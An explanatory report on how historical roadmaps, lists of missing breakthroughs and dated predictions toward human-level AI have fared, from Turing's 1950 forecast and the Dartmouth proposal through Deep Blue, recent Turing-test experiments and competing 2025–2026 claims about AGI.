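# How roadmaps and lists of missing breakthroughs toward human-level AI have fared

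## What a roadmap to human-level AI claims, and how it can be scored

A roadmap to human-level AI describes a path from the machines of its day to a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. Some roadmaps give steps in order. Others only name the remaining problems, or say how many there are or how far along researchers already are. Such claims go back to 1950, and many are old enough to compare with what engineers went on to build. The comparison is complicated because a list of problems can be wrong in ways that a predicted date cannot, and because authors have not all meant the same thing by human-level AI.

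### The goal and the vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a newer name for roughly the same goal as human-level AI. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025). "General" distinguishes AGI from programs that do only one thing well, much as a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

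Two approaches have dominated AI. In symbolic AI, which led from the 1950s to the 1980s, programmers write explicit symbols and rules, and the program searches through them for an answer. In deep learning, which has led since about 2012, engineers start with an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple numerical units, and adjust the connections between the units until the network gives good answers on a large body of data. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are deep-learning systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text. It matters which approach an author had in mind, because a neural network may not lack the same things as a rule-based program.

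In this report, an ingredient is an ability, a method or a body of knowledge that an author says human-level AI needs. A breakthrough is a new idea needed to supply an ingredient, rather than more work or computing power applied to known ideas. A milestone is an observable achievement that people take as a sign of progress, such as beating the world chess champion. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score systems, and it is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum.

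None of this defines the goal itself, and published definitions differ. Many expert surveys are about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a wording that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes from a survey by Müller and Bostrom. OpenAI's charter uses the wording "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that did most jobs about as well as an average employee would meet the survey's definition but not the charter's. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists another definition, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote into a contract. Under that definition, AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which a narrow product with enough customers could do.

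Even "human-level" has no fixed standard. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare or how to combine the results, so *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the phrase as a sociological comparison and rejects it as a definition. As a result, the same system can be AGI by one definition and not by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early large model. The two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Anyone scoring a roadmap therefore has to write down its author's own definition first and hold the author to it.

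### Four kinds of claim

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorts predictions by type and method. It recommends reducing each one to a claim that observation could refute, without making it weaker or stronger than its author did. The paper addresses statements about AI in general. For roadmaps, it helps to separate four claims that authors often treat as one.

A dated prediction states that a milestone, or human-level AI itself, will arrive by a given year. It can be proved wrong once that year has passed, provided that other people can tell whether the event has happened. The inventor Ray Kurzweil left little to interpret when he wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, another of Armstrong and Sotala's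 examples, requires a close reading of the original paper to find out what would count. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which draws on an interview in TIME, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects that before the end of 2026 the company will have a system that he will consider AGI. That prediction depends on Altman's own judgement, which nobody else can observe. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it said it would define that term "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). This target is easier to check than Altman's prediction, at least once OpenAI has published the definition.

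A predicted date can be too late as well as too early. A forecaster who says 2060 is badly wrong if human-level AI arrives in 2030, although this error attracts less mockery than the reverse. Forecasters also revise their dates. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. A fair record keeps all three forecasts, each with the date he made it, because keeping only the latest would drop earlier ones that might have proved wrong.

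A list of missing ingredients claims that each item is necessary for human-level AI, but it doesn't specify how long any item will take. In April 2026 Hassabis named several problems that researchers still had to solve, including continual learning (learning lastingly from new experience after training), memory and more reliable reasoning, but nobody can derive his date from that list. Some authors also imply that the items are jointly sufficient, so that a machine with all of them would be at human level. A human-level machine that lacks an item would refute the claim of necessity, and a machine that has every item but still falls short would refute the claim of sufficiency. Authors seldom say which claim they mean, so it is hard to tell whether a later result counts against them.

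Someone who says that two or three breakthroughs remain is claiming that AI needs that many new ideas and that the rest is work. Armstrong and Sotala call the work "grind" and the new ideas "insight". People estimate grind tolerably well; release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, even though they can write the conjecture down. An author who expects two more breakthroughs in AI usually has no such statement of what is missing. The count would turn out too high if engineers reached human-level AI by scaling, that is, by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with largely the same method. If the expected ideas came and the machine still fell short, the count would be too low. The count is also hard to score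 because there is no standard for what makes up one breakthrough. One historian of the field could treat continual learning as a single idea and another could treat it as four. The only solution is to name the breakthroughs beforehand, which turns the count into a list.

Finally, a percent-complete estimate is a claim that researchers have covered a certain share of the way. It is only as checkable as the total it is measured against, whether that is an amount of work or a number of ingredients. In the same TIME interview, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae rightly adds that this is an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists for it. The estimate is hard to refute, because even if the remaining 20% took twenty years, Chen could reply that he had been measuring ideas rather than time. A week after Infobae's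 report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. An outsider cannot tell whether the company covered the remaining 20% in that week or the two men use different scales. Percentages with a published scale are easier to check. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out tests of separate abilities and combines the results into one score, which other researchers can recompute and dispute, though the paper includes a warning that the combined score could mislead.

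### What can happen to an item on a list

Of the four, lists give the most to score, because each item can be scored separately. Suppose a researcher names five things a machine needs before it can match people, and somebody checks her list twenty years later.

| Ingredient | What she wrote | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Larger collections of labelled photographs will teach machines to name everyday objects | They did |
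| Translation | Linguists must first write down the rules of meaning | A neural network translates well after training on translated texts; nobody wrote the rules |
| Physical common sense | A machine has it when it passes a school physics exam | A machine passes the exam, yet cannot say what happens to a full cup on a tilted tray |
| A body | A machine must move about in the world to learn what words mean | Machines without bodies use words as well as people do |
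| Creativity | A machine has it when readers cannot tell its stories from published ones | Readers cannot tell; she now says that creativity means founding a new genre |

Vision was solved by the route she named. Translation was solved too, but not by the method she expected. A scorer should record both facts about translation, because her rules of meaning would have appeared in any count of remaining breakthroughs, and that breakthrough never happened.

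In physical common sense, systems reached a milestone without the ability it was meant to show, much as a student might pass an exam by absorbing thousands of old papers. Most cases are less clear, because people keep disagreeing about whether the system has the ability. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out their goals without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, nonetheless declined to treat a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca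 la llegada* (2026) explains that the benchmark's environments are bounded and deterministic, with closed goals, and that the outside world has none of these properties. The result is strong evidence about exploring small, unfamiliar worlds, but how much more it shows is an open question.

A body proved unnecessary, at least for using words. Whether an item is necessary always depends on how the goal is defined. *A Definition of AGI* leaves physical tasks out of AGI and assigns them to a separate notion, "Replacement AI", a machine that could take over the whole economy. If that is the goal, a body is again a requirement. Any verdict is also provisional until a human-level machine exists, because an item that easier tasks did not need may still matter for harder ones.

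Creativity is an item that its author redefined after success. By her original wording the machine has passed.

A roadmap can also fail by leaving out a necessary ingredient, which the table cannot show because it covers only the listed items. Suppose that the machines of year twenty cannot learn a new job over several weeks because they retain nothing from one day to the next, and nobody had listed continual learning. That omission would not count against the claim that each listed item is necessary, but it would refute the claim that the five together are sufficient.

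The same facts can give different scores for the field's progress. A scorer who counts every closed item reports five out of five. A stricter scorer requires the abilities themselves, removes having a body from the list and adds continual learning, which gives three out of five, or two if the new meaning of creativity is accepted.

### The AI effect and its opposite

The imaginary researcher's treatment of creativity is an example of the AI effect, the common habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less. Béchard notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 drew little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine intelligence in this way to keep something distinctive for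 humanity. The habit makes progress look smaller than it is, because solved items drop off the lists and new ones replace them. A reader who sees only the current list may conclude that there has been no progress.

Still, some revisions are legitimate. The pseudonymous blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, calls the usual complaint about moving goalposts "too quick" and compares such achievements to false summits. A climber who reaches what looked like the top from below, and then sees more mountain, has learned something. The objection is sound, but without a limit it could justify any revision. A reasonable limit is to require an example of something that the old criterion was supposed to guarantee and the machine fails to do. The critic who says that the physics exam did not show common sense can cite the tilted tray, but the researcher who now wants a new genre has no such failure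 of her old notion of creativity to cite.

Others do the opposite and declare success by loosening the definition. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser observes that the field used to move the boundary after each advance to keep people and machines apart, but that the leading laboratories have lately been trying to collapse it. Three days after the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, using a list of ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, thought that Astra might meet one or two. The list is only their own proposal, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Under OpenAI's charter, a declaration of AGI would need evidence about most economically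 valuable work, which a benchmark of small game worlds does not provide.

However, someone can declare AGI early without loosening the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This is consistent with Agüera y Arcas's definition, which separates generality from level of skill and so counts even the first, barely articulate language models as general. He also thinks many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence, which would make the definition stricter. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed the term early on, asks for a system that has read far less than people have and learns much better than they do, so a machine could match every living professional and still not meet his standard.

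The answer also matters financially. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. A panel of experts must now verify any such declaration, and Béchard asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

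## The first lists of what was needed, 1950 to 1961

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed something that a panel verifying AGI could look for, although he was trying to avoid definitions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit out of sight and type their answers. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The Turing test comes from this game.

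The article also contains a forecast, an estimate of the work involved and some advice about method, so it is close to a roadmap.

### Turing's billion digits

Turing believed that in about fifty years, programmers could make a computer with a billion bits of storage play the game so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool at least 30% of interrogators. People often misquote this forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, says in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Turing expected a 70% chance of fooling a person. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of the forecast, not the test. To pass the test, the machine must mislead interrogators as often as the man did, which researchers now usually take to mean half the time.

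The billion bits came from a comparison with the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought that most of it held visual impressions, so a billion bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, should be enough for conversation. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. Turing himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

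60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

This roughly matches the storage he had allowed. Brooks remarks that 3,000 programmer-years is tiny by the standards of many later software systems. A more serious fault is that the calculation treats the whole task as grind, in Armstrong and Sotala's sense, and assumes that the sixty programmers would know what to write. If they didn't, a team that had written half a billion digits might be half finished or might have made no progress. Turing was aware of part of this difficulty. He wrote that his calculation held only if nothing went into the wastepaper basket, and he wanted a quicker method.

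Turing's quicker method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could write the mechanism and a teacher could supply the rest. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, as evolution does but faster. Rewards and punishments would help, but they carry very little information, so the machine would also need to take instruction in some language. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. Some people favoured starting with chess, while others favoured giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English. Turing didn't know which was right and wanted researchers to try both.

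The machines that now play Turing's game well resemble his child machine more than the program his sixty programmers would have written. Engineers wrote a fairly short learning procedure, and the network learned the rest from text. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but language models read far more than any person could in a lifetime. They are also much larger than he expected. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times the billion he allowed. His estimate could still be right, since nobody has shown how small a successful machine could be.

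### How machines came to pass the test

By the end of 2000, no program could fool three in ten interrogators in open conversation. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed. It had met the threshold in Turing's forecast fourteen years late, but it was still easy to tell from a person most of the time. The boy's supposed age and imperfect English also excused many strange answers.

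Language models did much better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with the best prompt (written instructions to the model) tested. They took real people for people in 66% of games, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. In a much larger online game described in *Who are you?*, with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players facing a bot identified it correctly only 60% of the time. In both experiments, interrogators talked to one witness at a time, which makes the game easier for the machine because they have no real person to compare it with.

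The same two researchers then ran the harder version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which they circulated in 2025 and published in *PNAS* the following year. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analyzed 1,023 games. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models received only background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A third experiment, with 205 online workers, had fifteen-minute games and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the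 human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

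A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% over the two five-minute experiments and LLaMa won 56%. Interrogators could usually spot ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%, which is enough for Turing's forecast but not for his test. The forecast came true about 25 years late, or about 23 if GPT-4's one-witness games count.

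It is less clear whether the machines have the ability Turing had in mind. His sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of being human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. The models' need for a persona is another reason for doubt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

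A later experiment weakens that last objection. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from the description that human players received, then ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The judges relied heavily on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and it misled them. With so few games, judges with a true accuracy of nearly two thirds could still produce such a result by chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of indistinguishability than the American ones, but it does show that a researcher need not invent the character.

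Turing also predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Many people now say that a chatbot is thinking, but others still dispute this.

### Seven topics for one summer

Turing had left the choice of a starting point open. Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and two other American researchers (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their paper, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its name. It rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and its agenda listed seven aspects of the problem.

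| Topic | What the proposers wrote | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Writing good programs is a bigger obstacle than the capacity of machines | Capacity mattered far more than they thought |
| Using a language | Much of thought may consist of handling words by rules of reasoning and conjecture | Machines use language well, having learned from text without stated rules |
| Neuron nets | Arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts needs more theory | Neural networks became the dominant approach, with practice well ahead of theory |
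| Size of a calculation | A measure of difficulty would help programs avoid trying every answer | It grew into complexity theory, a separate branch of computer science |
| Self-improvement | Some schemes exist and deserve study | Programs improve with practice; how far one can redesign itself is in dispute |
| Abstractions | Machines should form abstractions from sensory and other data | Neural networks do this to some extent; researchers disagree about how far |
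| Randomness and creativity | Creative thinking may be competent thinking plus some guided randomness | Language models choose words partly at random; the idea about creativity is still a conjecture |

The list's choice of subjects has lasted well. It includes neural networks, even though, as Brooks recalls, no computer at the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory for running programs. The judgements about method were worse. The proposers expected to describe an ability and then program it, but the systems that succeeded with language were built by people who never described how to use it. The list also omits the everyday knowledge a machine would need, which later researchers came to see as a central problem.

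The Dartmouth proposers expected a carefully selected group to make "a significant advance" on "one or more" of the problems, though later accounts sometimes say they promised to solve AI in a summer. History of Data Science's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project* quotes McCarthy as later saying he had believed they could make "real progress" if everyone interested worked together without distractions. This was optimistic, but it was not a dated prediction of human-level AI. The most concrete thing shown at Dartmouth in 1956 was a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought with them, as the encyclopedia article *Allen Newell* recounts, and they had designed it before the summer began.

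### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. With the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the target theorem. First it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A instead. It could also prove "A implies C" by chaining "A implies B" and "B implies C".

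One of the program's short proofs was of "if p implies not-p, then not-p". It used the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "X implies Y" as "not-X or Y", so the program could rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which completed the proof.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but don't guarantee an answer. For example, it gave priority to known theorems that were similar in structure to the one it was trying to prove.

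Its successor, which became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS, was supposed to work on any subject. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. Its main method was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. For example, the program might have to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

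1. GPS compares the two expressions and notices that R is on the left in one and on the right in the other.
2. In its table, the rule that "A and B" may become "B and A" is one of those that change position.
3. The rule fits, so GPS applies it and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R".

With R in place, GPS compares the expressions again and finds that the remaining difference is inside the brackets. Another rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "not-Q implies P", and a third turns this into "Q or P", which completes the task. When a useful rule doesn't fit the current expression, GPS sets a new goal of changing the expression so that the rule fits. People do much the same when they need to drive to work, find that the car battery is flat, and look for a new battery.

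This looked like most of the answer because a machine had proved theorems, which was work for educated people, by methods that people recognised in themselves. GPS also separated the method from the subject, so the same means-ends procedure could handle logic exercises and missionaries-and-cannibals river-crossing puzzles, as long as somebody supplied the right table. The remaining work seemed to be producing more tables and faster computers. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites earlier historians who reported that many young researchers were convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. These researchers also regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that would be solved within years.

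GPS's strategy was general, but the table was its weak point because people had to decide what the objects, differences and operations were before the program started. That is easy in logic exercises and river puzzles, where the rules are explicit. Someone trying to settle a quarrel between neighbours has no such list of operations, and choosing what to consider is a large part of the problem.

### Minsky's five areas

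Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, tried to explain how the ingredients fitted together. His January 1961 article, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. In a later interview, he said he thought its 300 references had helped establish the field as serious.

The argument begins with search. A machine that can check a proposed answer can in principle find one by trying every possibility, but interesting problems have too many possibilities to try. Minsky estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰ paths through a game of draughts and about 10¹²⁰ through a game of chess. Even a computer made from every particle in the galaxy could not try all the paths in chess, so better hardware alone would not be enough.

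The other areas reduce or replace search. With pattern recognition, a machine classifies its situation and tries only methods that suit that type. Learning directs the search according to what worked before, but exact situations seldom recur, so the machine also has to recognise when a new case resembles an old one. Planning replaces a large search with a smaller one, as when a traveller chooses the airports before looking up the bus. To deal with many kinds of problem, a machine must use induction, the broadest of the five areas, to build a model of its surroundings that covers cases it has not met.

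Minsky did not claim that the list was complete. He said that there was no accepted theory of intelligence, called the analysis his own, and declined in the article to guess about the future. Even so, one of his judgements, about hill-climbing, can be scored. In hill-climbing, a machine makes small changes to its settings and keeps going in whatever direction improves the result. He recognised the method's great virtue, that the effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But he thought that on hard problems most small changes would make no difference, leaving the machine to wander on a plateau, and he doubted that any one simple mechanism of this kind would yield an efficient general problem solver.

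Engineers now train neural networks by a relative of hill-climbing. They calculate which small change to each of billions of settings would reduce the errors, make all the changes together, and repeat. They also design networks whose output varies smoothly with the settings, which largely avoids the plateaus. Minsky was right about the systems he knew, and he could still say that no single mechanism has produced human-level AI. But he underestimated how much this one would achieve, and anyone who used his doubts as a roadmap would have pursued other methods.

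The five areas did not stay separate either. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to the American defence research agency, said that programs could no longer be divided cleanly into pattern recognition, induction, tree search, learning and planning. On harder and more practical problems, events at one level kept requiring attention at others. Progress therefore could not be scored by counting finished areas, because no area could be finished separately.

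### The four predictions of 1957

Minsky avoided dates, but Simon had already given some. On 14 November 1957 he addressed the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, presenting joint work with Newell that was published early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They conceded that computing and operations research had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), and they expected heuristic programs to take machines beyond these. They predicted that in an undated "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave four other predictions a ten-year limit, which ran out in November 1967.

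The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. According to AGIRecord, a website that tallies AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, about thirty years late. The title was not at stake in that match, but the win is close enough to count. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an early skeptic who had read about the RAND chess program behind the prediction and laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

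They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had by 1967. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but people had made the conjecture and devised the proof. William McCune's program EQP came closer in 1996, when it proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through the consequences of its equations. This was a new theorem, proved 29 years late, but the program had not come up with the conjecture. A computer arguably made a mathematical discovery in 2023, when Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which has a language model write small programs and keeps the best, found a larger solution than any previously known to a problem about sets of points. Mathematicians may disagree about whether that result is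 important enough to count.

The music prediction has the vaguest test. It was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, but it won more attention as an experiment than as music. The best case for fulfilment is David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which broke a composer's works into pieces and recombined them by rules. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, the audience mistook its imitation of Bach for real Bach. But the test called for critics, not a concert audience, and Bach had already done the hardest part of the work. A lenient scorer would count the prediction as fulfilled thirty years late, though a strict one would object that it never specified which critics had to accept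 the music.

The fourth prediction was that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. It came from Newell and Simon's own work. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a theory should predict how a person performs on a given task and specify the processes responsible, and a running program does both. By 1967 many psychologists described the mind as a processor of information, and some later wrote working models of memory and learning. But the prediction failed, because most theories in psychology were not programs then and are not now.

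None of Simon and Newell's four predictions came true by the date they gave. Ignoring the date, the chess prediction clearly succeeded, the ones about theorems and music are arguable, and the one about psychology failed. They did best where the task had explicit rules and an obvious winner.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. To choose a move, it searched through the possible replies to each move it could make, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence on factors such as material and king safety, and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue.

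A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead, six for each side, would mean examining about 3 billion billion lines of play. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, and at that speed the search would take more than 500 years. Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search by dropping a move once the program has found one reply that refutes it, without studying the other replies. If the program happens to try the best moves first, only about 2 billion lines remain, which would take about ten seconds. Real searches don't always try the best moves first, so they have to examine more lines, and Deep Blue also followed forcing lines much deeper.

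The speed came from 480 chips that the team had designed only for chess, with circuits that generated moves and scored positions. Grandmasters helped to prepare the machine's openings and adjust how it scored positions. Minsky's 10¹²⁰ turned out not to matter much, because a program can beat the champion by searching more of the game than he does, without searching all of it.

Researchers in the 1950s thought that a machine could not become chess champion through search alone. They believed it would have to select promising lines as people do, using principles that would carry over to other work, so a win would have been strong evidence of general ability. Deep Blue won with little of that selectivity and without the general ability they had expected. Its knowledge was specific to chess, and much of it was built into the wiring, so it could not have played draughts without new chips and a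 new scoring system.

Brooks traces two lasting methods to the work on games, although it did not reveal the principles of thought that some researchers had expected to learn from chess. Tree search became a basic tool of computer science. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, was central to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go players.

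## Bold predictions, early critics and longer timetables, 1960 to 1979

Simon and Newell had predicted breakthroughs within ten years in chess, theorem proving, music and psychology, but they had set no date for human-level AI. A few researchers did so in the 1960s, and all of their dates have passed. Their critics mostly judged the pace of progress more accurately, although some called tasks impossible that computers now do.

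### Simon, Minsky and a magazine article

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". People usually quote this without the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser reprints. Simon was forecasting the jobs of 1980, and he expected comparative advantage to determine them. If machines are scarce, and a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a clerk but only twice as much gardening, the employer does best by assigning the machine to bookkeeping and the clerk to gardening, even though the machine is better at both. Simon thought people would keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some face-to-face services and some problem-solving that follows no set procedure.

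Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. The passage does soften the forecast about employment. But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything, so the passage doesn't weaken the technical claim, which was plainly wrong by 1980. Simon's ranking of jobs was more accurate, since computers took over much of the work of payroll clerks long before any robot could cope with a building site.

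Minsky was vaguer in 1961, when he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and lived until 2016. In 1967 he was more definite and wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue won its chess match in 1997, but no computer of the time could hold an open conversation or describe an ordinary photograph, so the prediction failed.

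The most extravagant prediction of the period appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would become a genius within a few months of starting to educate itself. Other researchers reportedly thought this was wishful and suggested 15 years instead.

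Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called it made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about. He also claimed that Shakey, once programmed, could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said his group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. A fair assessment of Minsky's record should leave out the quotation, but this doesn't improve the record much because the 1967 prediction is in his own words.

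### Good's moving date

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published several forecasts over eleven years. By 1965 he was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.

| Year of text | What Good expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it comes within a century at all | 1972 to 1989 |
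| 1962 | A machine that can design better machines, for somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not within the century | By the end of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

The descriptions differ a little, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Still, between 1962 and 1970 Good's central date became sixteen years later, moving from 1978 to 1994. He deserves credit for stating ranges and revising them in public, but even the latest range ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

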